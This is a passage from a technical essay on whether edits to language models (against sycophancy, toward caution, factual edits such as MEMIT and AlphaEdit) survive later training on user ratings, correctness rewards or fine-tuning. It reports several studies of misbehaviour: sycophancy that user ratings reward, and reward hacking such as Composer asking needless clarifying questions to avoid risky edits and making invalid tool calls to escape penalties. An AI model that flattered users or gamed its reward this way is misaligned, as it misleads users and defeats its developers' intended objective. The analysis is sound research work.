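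Two hundred people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version lower than the default by 0.64 points for satisfaction, 0.78 for respect and 0.52 for trust. In a separate study of 198 people who revised emails with a model's feedback, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, so the objective version was no less useful for that task.

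The two sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the default. If this holds more widely, user ratings would push an edited model back towards its old level of flattery, far enough to undo the edit but not much further. The evidence for this limit is weak, because a study with about fifty people per version can easily miss a small difference.

It is also unclear whether users disliked the disagreement itself or the tone that came with it, because the instructions changed both, and Naveed and Fain say that they cannot separate the two. If users object to disagreement, training on their ratings would work directly against the edit. If they object to a cold manner, training could satisfy them by making the corrections friendlier, and the edit could survive.

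### Agreement with users who are right

The largest set of measurements comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. The researchers, at Meta, first judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Then, in three public human preference datasets, they measured how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the other response and subtracted how often it was less agreeable.

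| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three collections, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user is right, and in those cases raters are preferring good answers. Some raters clearly prefer correction. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to study diverse values, the preferred response was less agreeable on invalid moral claims and on unsupported claims that people made about themselves (−7.7%). The Chatbot Arena result is worrying because voters there favoured agreement most strongly on moral claims that the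 researchers judged invalid.

Ratings could weaken an edit even if they reward agreement only when the user is right. Suppose an edit made the model disagree too often, including with users who are right. Those users would give it poor ratings, and training would correctly teach it to agree with them more. If the model learned this as a general habit of agreeing, it would go back to flattering users who make false claims, even though no rating had rewarded that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar worry about ordinary training data, where many valid claims may teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. In the terms of the previous section, the reward gap on false claims would be zero, and the erosion would come through the shared weights.

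### Users who rate answers to their own prompts

A chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up is rating an answer to their own message, while hired labellers often rate answers to messages that someone else wrote. Shapira and colleagues call feedback author-coupled when the rater wrote the message, and they conjecture that it rewards sycophancy more than feedback from other raters does.

They start from two reasons a rater may prefer agreement. The rater may like a response because it seems kind to the user, even while knowing the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's false belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. The second reason depends on who does the rating, because a user who sincerely states a false belief always holds it, whereas a stranger may not.

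The effect could be large enough to change the sign of the gap. As a made-up example, suppose people who hold a false belief prefer the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and people who know better prefer it 30% of the time. If users who hold the belief rate the answers to their own prompts, agreement wins 70% of comparisons. If labellers rate them instead, and one in five shares the belief, agreement wins only 38%. The same responses could therefore have a positive gap when users rate them and a negative gap when labellers do.

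The figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly fit the conjecture. On invalid moral claims, the gap was far larger in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, than in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose responses as if they had written the requests. From low-stakes to high-stakes conversations, the gap rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. Perhaps the stakes feel real only to people with a problem of their own. Over all claims, however, HH-RLHF had the larger gap. The datasets also differ in their models, their instructions to raters and the claims people made, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of having written the request. A better test would have the people who wrote the requests and strangers rate the same pairs of responses.

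If the conjecture is right, a developer who measures the reward gap beforehand with hired labellers will underestimate how strongly training on users' ratings will counteract the edit after release.

### Ratings after the consequences

Users may enjoy a flattering answer at first and regret it later. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If later ratings favour honesty, this change could make training on user feedback strengthen an edit against sycophancy instead of weakening it.

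Ratings from Claude.ai suggest that this would work only for some kinds of flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which the model could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users rated these conversations above the baseline. The most common way of distorting beliefs was to validate what the user already thought. Ratings fell below the baseline when users had acted on the model's advice and regretted it, for example by sending a message the model had drafted that later felt false to them. But they did not fall below it when users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and most of those users still held the beliefs.

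A delayed rating can support the edit only if the user has found out that the flattering answer was wrong. A user whose business plan fails may find out, but one whose belief in a conspiracy theory was encouraged by the model may stay grateful for years.

Companies may also measure long-term satisfaction by whether people keep using the product, which doesn't necessarily favour honesty. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Meta's chatbot who gave more heart reactions on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the rate of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This is only a correlation, but it gives no sign that the responses people love at once later drive them away.

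More data of the same kind may not show what users really want. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple model of repeated choice that an observer who sees only a person's actions cannot tell someone with a fixed bias from an unbiased person in different circumstances.

### When the average gap has the wrong sign

Suppose an edit has cut a model's rate of flattery to 5% on every prompt, and the developer now trains on user ratings. Flattery earns 0.3 more than honesty on 35% of the traffic and 0.2 less on the other 65%. The share of 35% is in the range that Shapira and colleagues found for prompts with a mistaken user, while the sizes of the gaps are invented. The average gap is

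0.35 × 0.3 − 0.65 × 0.2 = −0.025.

A developer who looked only at this average would conclude that the ratings slightly support the edit. The best policy for this reward may nevertheless flatter much more than before. If all responses of one kind earn the same reward on a given prompt, and the edited model is the fixed reference for the KL penalty, the formula from the previous section gives these rates of flattery after training:

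| Weight of the penalty | Where flattery pays | Where honesty pays | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8% | 4.5% | 4.97% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 35% |

The overall rate falls very slightly with a strong penalty, as the average gap predicts, but rises when the penalty weight is below about 1.06. It can rise because a rate of 5% has much more room to increase than to decrease. Even a rate of zero on the 65% of prompts where honesty earns more reward would lower the overall rate by only 3.25 percentage points, while the other 35% could raise it by more than 33.

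If the developer tested only on prompts of the second kind, they could miss the change. At a penalty weight of 0.1, flattery on those prompts would fall from 5% to 0.7%, so the edit would appear to work better than before, even though the model flattered half of the time on the other prompts.

These calculations assume that the model can learn a separate habit for each kind of prompt. If it instead had a single tendency to flatter that applied everywhere, the average gap would decide the outcome, and at the same penalty weight of 0.1 the rate would fall to 3.9% on all prompts. Real models are somewhere between these extremes. The edit by O'Brien and colleagues lowered flattery in philosophy and raised it in politics, so models can treat subjects differently. An edit that acts on a general tendency to flatter might withstand this training better than one that changes behaviour subject by subject,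 because training on prompts where honesty earns more reward would help keep flattery down on the others.

In practice, the share of traffic on which flattery is rewarded may be much smaller than 35% but concentrated in sensitive subjects. *Who's in Charge?* found potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. A coding reward that supports honesty could dominate the average while ratings of relationship advice weakened the edit where users most need it.

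### Training on user approval

Meta has tried training on user approval in production. Han and colleagues used the heart reactions mentioned above. Only about one response in a thousand gets a heart, so they trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would get one. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on rewards for helpfulness and safety plus the predicted heart reward, which had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

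In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the model trained with a heart-reward weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the model trained without a heart reward, and the model with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Their average helpfulness scores were 4% and 16% lower. Responses became more cheerful, and the model with the higher weight began to end conversations for no reason. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

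Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and their results leave it unclear whether it rose or fell. Their reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so on a question of fact it might score a friendly correction about the same as a friendly endorsement. Such a reward would threaten an edit against sycophancy mainly if the edited model's corrections sounded less cheerful than its agreement. But the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warm tone is hard to separate from agreement.

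*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's chat models for social use. The developers judged reward models based on thumbs-up ratings unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, because users tend to rate at flattering moments when a conversation ends. They used these models to rank candidate responses instead. Ranking is milder than training directly on the reward, but it still selects some responses over others, and the best-of-N results suggest that it would favour flattery wherever the scores do.

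This system's penalty is measured against a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints, so it would do less to preserve an edit present at the start as training went on. However, the developers also learned to limit how hard they optimised. The reward model scored one version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, yet a measure of how much people used that version fell by 2.9%. After that, the developers aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. They set this limit for commercial reasons, but it would also slow the erosion of an edit.

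Only one of these training experiments measured sycophancy directly, and it used a model as the judge instead of users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They had another model write a scoring guide for each value and one for its opposite, without mentioning sycophancy. Some guides openly rewarded flattery, such as the one for social harmony, which favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with GRPO on each guide and measured how often it agreed when it should have objected.

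After 1,000 steps, the average rate was 39.9% for the 20 values and 36.9% for their opposites, compared with 37.9% with a neutral judge. All 20 pairs differed in the expected direction. The average difference was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

The reward changed behaviour in the predicted direction, but slowly. Even the guide for social harmony produced a difference of only 4 points from its opposite. An edited model would probably change even more slowly at first. In the one-number model of GRPO from the previous section, a rate of 5% rises about eleven times more slowly than one of 38% under the same push. A 1,000-step run might then raise flattery by only a fraction of a percentage point, which a developer would hardly notice. But a product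 that retrains every few hours would continue past 1,000 steps, so flattery could keep rising.

None of these runs began with an internally edited model, so the claim that user ratings would erode an edit is an inference. Its least certain assumption is that an edited model responds to a reward in the same way as a model that never flattered much. The edited model might learn to flatter faster, because most of the mechanism behind the old behaviour is still in its weights and training only has to find a way around the edit, or more slowly, if the edit blocks the easiest route. Researchers could test this by training edited and naturally candid models with the same initial rate of flattery on the same ratings.

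## Edits that the deployment objective supports

Sometimes training after release rewards the behaviour that an edit installed. For example, an edit that makes a coding model contradict mistaken users may also help it write code that passes its tests. The claim then implies no erosion, because the gradient points the same way as the edit. Further training could strengthen the edited behaviour, leave it unchanged, or push it well past the level the developer wanted.

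### Training on correct answers

A reward for correct answers can make a model less sycophantic. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used GRPO to train SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 true/false questions. Every training prompt included a user's opinion, and in one run the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers tested the model on 100 new questions, asking each with and without an opinion. Adding the opinion changed 23% of answers before training and 5% after. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the prompt included an opinion and stayed the same when it did not, so the model had not simply learned more facts.

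Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, found an effect in the same direction in three older models. When a user challenged the models' correct answers, their accuracy was 12–18% before GRPO training and 31–45% after it. Accuracy without pressure was 52–58%, so the training recovered only part of the loss.

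Neither experiment began with an edited model. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) comes closer, because its researchers first installed habits such as checking and backtracking with a little fine-tuning. Models that had lacked these habits then improved much more under reinforcement learning on Countdown, a number puzzle, than they did without the fine-tuning. The researchers expect the task to determine which habits training amplifies and which it suppresses.

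A correctness reward opposes sycophancy only on prompts where going along with the user would lead to a wrong answer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured two open models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The stage did not reliably reduce sycophancy:

| Sycophancy measure | OLMo 3, before and after | Tülu 3, before and after |
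|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 63.8% → 67.9% | 45.1% → 45.7% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 81.8% → 93.5% | 92.0% → 93.5% |
| Flatters the user when giving personal advice | 87.9% → 86.8% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

OLMo 3 changed most on questions about politics, philosophy and language research, where it became much more likely to agree with the user. These questions have no correct answer to check, so a correctness reward does not train the model to disagree. Yang and colleagues could not trace the increase to particular data, because the developers release only the prompts and rewards for this stage.

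### When every answer earns the same reward

Under GRPO, training reinforces an edit less as the edit succeeds. Suppose a model answers a user's false claim eight times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it corrects the user and 0 if it agrees. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

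| Eight answers | Average reward | Advantage of each correction | Advantage of each agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct the user, 4 agree | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 correct the user, 1 agrees | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| All 8 correct the user | 1 | 0 | none in the group |
| All 8 agree | 0 | none in the group | 0 |

When all eight answers correct the user, they all earn full marks, so each reward equals the average and the standard deviation is zero. By convention, GRPO then sets every advantage to zero, and training reinforces none of the answers. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual monitoring misses this because the loss and the accuracy both look stable.

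If the model agrees only 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight samples consist entirely of corrections. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows more generally that the gradient shrinks as the spread of the rewards shrinks. In the earlier one-number model of GRPO with unlimited samples, a reward that supports the edit takes about 114 steps to lower flattery from 5% to 1% and another 435 to reach 0.1%. It would take longer with eight samples per group.

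Once the reward stops strengthening the edit, it also no longer keeps the edit from being undone. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all the rewards in a group of sampled responses are equal, only a separate KL penalty still changes the model, if the developer uses one. If the edit reduced flattery and the penalty pulls the model back toward its unedited version, flattery returns until it is common enough to appear in the samples, and the reward can then reduce it again.

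Live products often can't compare several answers to the same request. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which reproduces the online training of Cursor's autocomplete model, notes that each request usually gets one response and one reaction. RLinf therefore replaced GRPO with a method that scores each response on its own. If all responses earn the same positive reward under such a method, the average update is still zero. But each update reinforces whichever response the model gave, so the rate of the edited behaviour may drift at random.

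### Cursor's training loop

Cursor's real-time reinforcement learning for Composer, which Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, shows how a deployment objective can change a model in use. Jackson and colleagues write that each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, and uses those rewards to update all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the updated model through its evaluations, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing important has got worse.

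Completing a cycle in about five hours keeps the training almost entirely on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses it produced itself. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still improves the objective.

Each update can change any weight, so an edit confined to a few neurons would have no special protection. If none of the evaluations measured the edited behaviour, it could change from one release to the next without anyone noticing.

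In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the model's code edits stayed in users' codebases 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. If an edit to Composer's internal goals had made it more careful to follow a project's existing style, users would probably have kept more of its code, and the reward would have supported the goal edit. The gains are modest, but they show that training on live user reactions can move behaviour in the direction the developer intends.

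### Questions in place of code

Training also changed Composer in a way Cursor did not intend. Part of the reward depended on the code edits the model made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it would not be penalised for code it did not write. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, Composer's rate of editing code would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the behaviour.

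An invented formula shows how this can happen, since Jackson and colleagues do not give theirs. Suppose a bad code change earns −1, and a good change and a question both earn 0. If a change has a 90% chance of being good, it earns −0.1 on average, so asking is better by 0.1. At 99%, asking is still better by 0.01. Asking is better whenever the change has any chance of being bad. If each question earned −0.2, asking would be better only when the chance of a good change was below 80%.

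*When and What to Ask* (2026) trains models to request missing information with a reward that switches from favoring questions to favoring answers on the final turn. Before the final turn, a question that covers everything missing scores 1, a question that covers none of it scores −0.8, and answering too early scores −2. On the final turn, a correct answer scores 1 and another question scores −2. Computing this reward requires a list of what each request lacks, which a live product doesn't have.

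An edit that made a model's internal goals more cautious would probably have fared much as Composer's questions did. Suppose a developer edits a coding model to ask before 30% of risky changes instead of 10%, and wants the rate to stay there. A reward like Cursor's original one would support the edit at first but then push the rate past 30%, because nothing in the objective sets that level as the target. In the one-number model of GRPO, the rate climbs from 30% to 90% in about 71 steps. Starting from the unedited 10% would take about 107, so the edited model reaches 90% about 36 steps sooner. This is an inference by analogy, because Composer's caution came from training and not from an edit.

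Under the definition used here, an overshoot is not erosion, because the behaviour moves further from its level before the edit. The claim can therefore be correct even if the developer loses the behaviour they wanted. A new penalty on questions can correct the overshoot, but it is an opposing signal and will push the rate below 30% if it is too large.

### The reward that the system computes

Composer's other failure involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer could make one to avoid the negative reward it might receive for failing a task. It learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

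A discarded example can't reinforce anything directly, so the effect was probably indirect. Each penalised failure makes a genuine attempt less likely and the model's other possible responses more likely. Those included broken calls, which were never penalised.

Cursor wanted a model that completes users' tasks, but the reward its system computed opposed an edit that made Composer attempt difficult tasks and report its failures openly. This reward penalized an honest failure more than a broken tool call. Someone who knew only Cursor's aim would have expected training to support the edit. To predict whether training will support or oppose an edit, a developer has to calculate the reward gap from the rewards that reach the training step after all filtering.

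A reward can also support an edit that seems unrelated to it. In another run, Mytsyk and colleagues had each response predict what percentage of people would answer "true". They rewarded only how well the prediction matched the answers in the sampled group, not the response's own answer. Sycophancy still fell by about 14 points. They could not explain this, but suggested that responses giving the majority answer may also have made better predictions. If so, the majority answer earned more reward on average, and a covariance calculated from the actual rewards would have shown this.

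Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because users who want to finish their work will object, and each cheat becomes a bug report. This check works best for failures that users notice. A user may well mistake an unnecessary clarifying question for diligence, for example, and not object.

### One edit under two rewards

Suppose an edit makes a model more likely to correct a user's false premise, and the user asks it to prove a false theorem. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) turned competition problems into false statements and found that GPT-5, the best model they tested, gave sycophantic answers 29% of the time. Models often produced flawed proofs so convincing that experts had to check them by hand.

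A user who believes a theorem might rate a flawed proof of it highly. User ratings favour agreement on some prompts, so they may work against the edit here. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step, would reject the proof.

If the reward counts only proofs of the statement the user supplied, a false proof and an honest correction both earn 0, so the model learns nothing from either under GRPO. To support the edit, the developer must also give credit for a disproof. Software tests can reward corrections more naturally. If a user blames a library for a bug in their own file, the test keeps failing when the model goes along with them, but it can pass when the model corrects them.

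Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, show that training on prompts with no false or faulty premises can make a model less likely to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable problems. They trained four models on competition mathematics with a reward for correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that response to 30% of a set of unanswerable problems before training and 8% after. All the training questions had answers, so "I don't know" was never rewarded.

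In a second version, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training questions with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The same model then gave that response to 85% of the unanswerable problems. The habit carried over to factual questions, where the model gave that response 99% of the time, compared with 9% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 85% instead of 90%. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged about 25% accuracy on answerable problems when half the training questions were unanswerable, compared with 36% when none were. A correctness reward can therefore oppose an edit towards admitting ignorance or support it, depending on which questions the developer includes.

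*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a 2025 position paper, reports the same pattern more widely, with refusals often collapsing after such training and models attempting far more questions. Models can also exploit automatic tests. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on tasks that required it to rebuild a deleted feature and pass its tests, and found that creating such tasks on a large scale led to unexpected reward hacking.

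### Resisting users who are right

A reward for correct answers also rewards accepting valid corrections, so it should not make a model stubborn unless users are wrong too often in the training prompts. Suppose a model's own judgment is correct on 80% of true/false questions, whether the user is right or wrong. If users are wrong in 95% of the prompts, always contradicting them earns 0.95 on average, while following the model's own judgment earns 0.8. Contradicting users earns more whenever they are wrong more than 80% of the time. If users are right 70% of the time after release, a model that always contradicts them will be correct only 30% of the time.

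Beigi and colleagues tested for this problem by having the user tentatively suggest the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. The three models trained with GRPO accepted 48%, 36% and 50% of these corrections, while untrained models told to think step by step accepted 75%, 61% and 73%. The prompts also differed, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how far the training overshot.

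Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a larger effect when they used preferred and rejected answers to train Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the model gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its own errors 53.7 points less often when shown evidence. Teaching it both skills together made it give in 26.4 points less often and slightly improved its use of evidence. Each of the four models they tested still had a conflict between the two skills on at least one dataset.

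In these models, giving in to pressure and learning from evidence relied on many of the same neurons and attention heads. An internal edit against sycophancy may therefore make a model less open to evidence from the start, and a reward that supports the edit could make it even less open. A balanced set of prompts would help. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses training data with equal numbers of right and wrong user opinions so that the model does not learn to disagree with everyone.

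### Whether the goal survives as well

Even if a supporting reward keeps the measured rate where the developer wants it, the underlying disposition may have changed or never existed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a user's claim moves it. It measures firmness as the log-odds of the model's own answer against the one the user suggests. If a model's answer leads by 1.5 and the user's claim reduces the lead by 2, the model switches. If training raises the lead to 3, the same claim leaves the model's answer ahead by 1, so the model looks less sycophantic even though the user influences it as much as before.

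The fall from 23% to 5% that Mytsyk and colleagues measured may partly reflect firmer answers, because they counted only answers that changed. Measuring the shift in log-odds, which Hassani and colleagues tried to remove, would distinguish greater firmness from less deference. Yao and colleagues found, however, that when a user objected and named an alternative, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

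A count of changed answers can fail completely as a measure of sycophancy. In one run with a different reward, Mytsyk and colleagues' model collapsed onto a single answer. Under the prompt used in training, it appeared much less sycophantic because it hardly ever changed its answer, but its accuracy was close to chance.

Some evidence suggests that correctness training teaches more than a response to one kind of prompt. Mytsyk and colleagues also tried pinpoint tuning, which resembles an internal goal edit because it trains only the attention heads that seem responsible for sycophancy. It reduced sycophancy to 3% under the prompt used in training, but only to 19% under another prompt, where accuracy also fell by at least 12 points. The model trained with the correctness reward had sycophancy rates of 2% and 5% under the two prompts. Its behaviour changed more broadly, though both prompts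 asked the same kind of true/false question.

A developer cannot tell from the reward alone whether the goal survived. One model may ask questions because a request is unclear, and another because questions are never penalised. Whenever they behave alike they earn the same reward, so training does not favour either. They would differ once the reward changed or on requests that it did not cover, so a developer can look for the difference by measuring the edited behaviour in those cases. For an edit against sycophancy, questions of opinion would be a good test, since OLMo 3 became more agreeable on them during training that rewarded checkable answers.

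## Factual edits after fine-tuning on unrelated data

If an edit erodes only when later training contradicts it, training on unrelated data should leave it intact. The best measurements of this come from edits to facts rather than goals. A researcher changes a model's answer to one question, such as which sport Michael Jordan plays, fine-tunes the model on unrelated data, and then asks the question again.

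### Writing a fact into the weights

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), treats a weight matrix W inside a model as a lookup table. The matrix takes a key k, a list of activations that represents a subject such as Michael Jordan, and outputs a value Wk, which carries the information the model retrieves about him.

MEMIT first searches for a value that would make the model answer "baseball" instead of "basketball". It then looks for a change Δ to the matrix that gives the edited keys their new values while disturbing ordinary keys as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem, and its solution is

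Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts to be changed, and R is the difference between the values those keys should produce and the values they produce now. C₀ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, so it penalises changes most in the directions most common among those keys. MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers, six in GPT-J.

MEMIT balances storing new facts against preserving old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead almost entirely prohibits changes to the old ones. It allows changes only in the null space of the ordinary keys, meaning the directions in which those keys have no component. Such a change leaves the value of every ordinary key unchanged. In practice, the keys have some component in almost every direction, so AlphaEdit accepts directions in which the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts have very small components.

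### What fine-tuning did to the edits

In *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) edited open models with both methods and then fine-tuned them. The KDD 2026 conference version covers 254 configurations, with fine-tuning on commonsense questions or on multi-hop questions (those that require combining several facts). Neither kind of training targeted the edited facts.

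They compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices whose product is added to each chosen weight matrix. These are some of the results on zsRE, a set of real-world questions where the model has to produce the edited answer itself:

| Model and edit | Before the edit | After the edit | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
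|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 1,000 facts by AlphaEdit | 45.61% | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |
| Llama 2, 100 facts by MEMIT | 45.61% | 86.03% | 76.30% | 22.67% |
| GPT-J, 100 facts by MEMIT | 23.47% | 99.07% | 88.79% | 97.95% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1,000 facts by MEMIT | 32.80% | 77.85% | 43.51% | 81.22% |

In the clearest case of erosion, LoRA training reduced edited Llama 2's accuracy on the edited facts from 93.23% to 50.45%. Unedited Llama 2 scored 46.92% after the same training, so the edit's advantage shrank from about 48 points to less than 4. The training left comparable knowledge almost intact. Accuracy on neighbouring facts, which the edit was not supposed to change, fell only from 34.3% to 32.1%.

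The more dramatic fall, from 86.03% to 22.67%, is weaker evidence. The final score is far below the 45.61% that Llama 2 scored before editing, and accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by more than half, from 31.7% to 14.6%. Full fine-tuning seems to have damaged the model's ability to answer this kind of question at all, so the fall is little evidence of whether an edit is more fragile than anything else in the model.

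GPT-J kept nearly all its edits under full fine-tuning, but it also learned less than it did with LoRA. Without edits, it averaged 37% on the commonsense tasks after full fine-tuning and 64% after LoRA. An edit may survive because the later training changed little, but that can't be the whole explanation. Llama 2 also learned less from full fine-tuning than from LoRA, yet full fine-tuning damaged its edits more.

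How much of an edit appears to survive also depends on the test. On CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, the model only has to give the new answer a higher probability than the original one for an edit to count as successful. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits and LoRA training, Llama 2 passed this easier test on 52.4% of facts, compared with 11.4% for the unedited model after the same training. Nearly half of the edits' effect on these facts therefore survived, while less than a tenth survived on zsRE.

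Some of the paper's figures cannot be right. The 2025 version calls the fall from 93.23% to 50.45% the largest, but it is the largest only for LoRA training on zsRE. That version also reports that LoRA undid 22% of 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J on CounterFact, but the success rate fell only from 99.1% to 94.3%, and too few edits had been failing beforehand (under 1%) to make up the difference. For GPT-2 XL with 100 AlphaEdit edits, the zsRE scores after full fine-tuning match those of the unedited model on all three measures, so either the training completely erased the edits or someone copied the wrong row.

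These problems also affect the finding that AlphaEdit's edits are more fragile than MEMIT's. Under LoRA, the difference is clear in only one of three models, Llama 2. The fairest comparison is on CounterFact with 1,000 edits to that model, because both methods started near 100%. After LoRA, MEMIT's success rate was 94% and AlphaEdit's was 52.4%. On GPT-2 XL, the same training lowered MEMIT's success rate by 15 points and AlphaEdit's by 11, and on GPT-J neither fell by more than about a point.

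### Edits that improved

In the last row of the table, fine-tuning on commonsense questions raised edit success by 3.37 points. MEMIT edits of 100 and 10,000 facts in GPT-2 XL also improved slightly. The same training lowered the unedited model's score from 32.8% to 18%, so it had not taught the model the facts.

Cheng and colleagues found some edits that failed at first and succeeded only after fine-tuning. One was meant to make the model give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterward. They noticed that edits that emerged this way, like those that lasted, tended to have common words as their answers, while edits that vanished often had rare ones, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi.

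Another possibility is that the edit had already made the right answer likely, and practice at answering questions taught the model to give an answer of the right type. The results on CounterFact, which scores only the relative probability of two answers, fit this explanation. Full fine-tuning left GPT-2 XL's MEMIT edits unchanged or slightly worse on that test. Cheng and colleagues did not repeat the full fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, so a gain of three points may also be partly luck.

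### Edited facts and original knowledge

Fine-tuning can make a model forget many things, so the loss of an edit is better evidence that edits are especially fragile if the model's other knowledge survives. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well a model retained edited and unedited facts. They replaced 50 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled well with false ones and left another 100 such facts unchanged. They then trained the edited model on web text, other facts in the same format, film reviews to classify, or instructions with answers.

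They also removed every training text that shared a significant word with the edited prompts or their true answers. This makes the training about as unrelated to the edits as it can easily be.

The edited facts were still lost more easily than the original ones. About 80% of the original facts remained after editing, and further training barely changed that figure. Edits made with ROME, a predecessor of MEMIT that changes one fact at a time, survived poorly under three of the four kinds of training, including training on ordinary web text. The exception was training on other facts in the same format, where ROME's edits lasted better than those of any other method.

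A larger model, Llama 3 8B, showed the same pattern after training on instructions:

| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Original facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN, in which a second network computes the edit | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN's result means that edited facts need not be fragile. MALMEN changed the last few layers, but it also calculates its changes differently from the other methods, so we can't tell from Wen and Zhang's results which of these protected the edits.

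A strong edit can fade when the model is later fine-tuned on unrelated data. Wen and Zhang used ROME to teach GPT-2 XL that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5. The edited model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%, while the original model had given the true answer, "Microsoft", only 25.8%. After less than half a pass of fine-tuning on web text, the probability of "Apple" was down to 29.7%. By the end of the second pass, "Apple" had dropped out of the top three and "Intel" ranked first.

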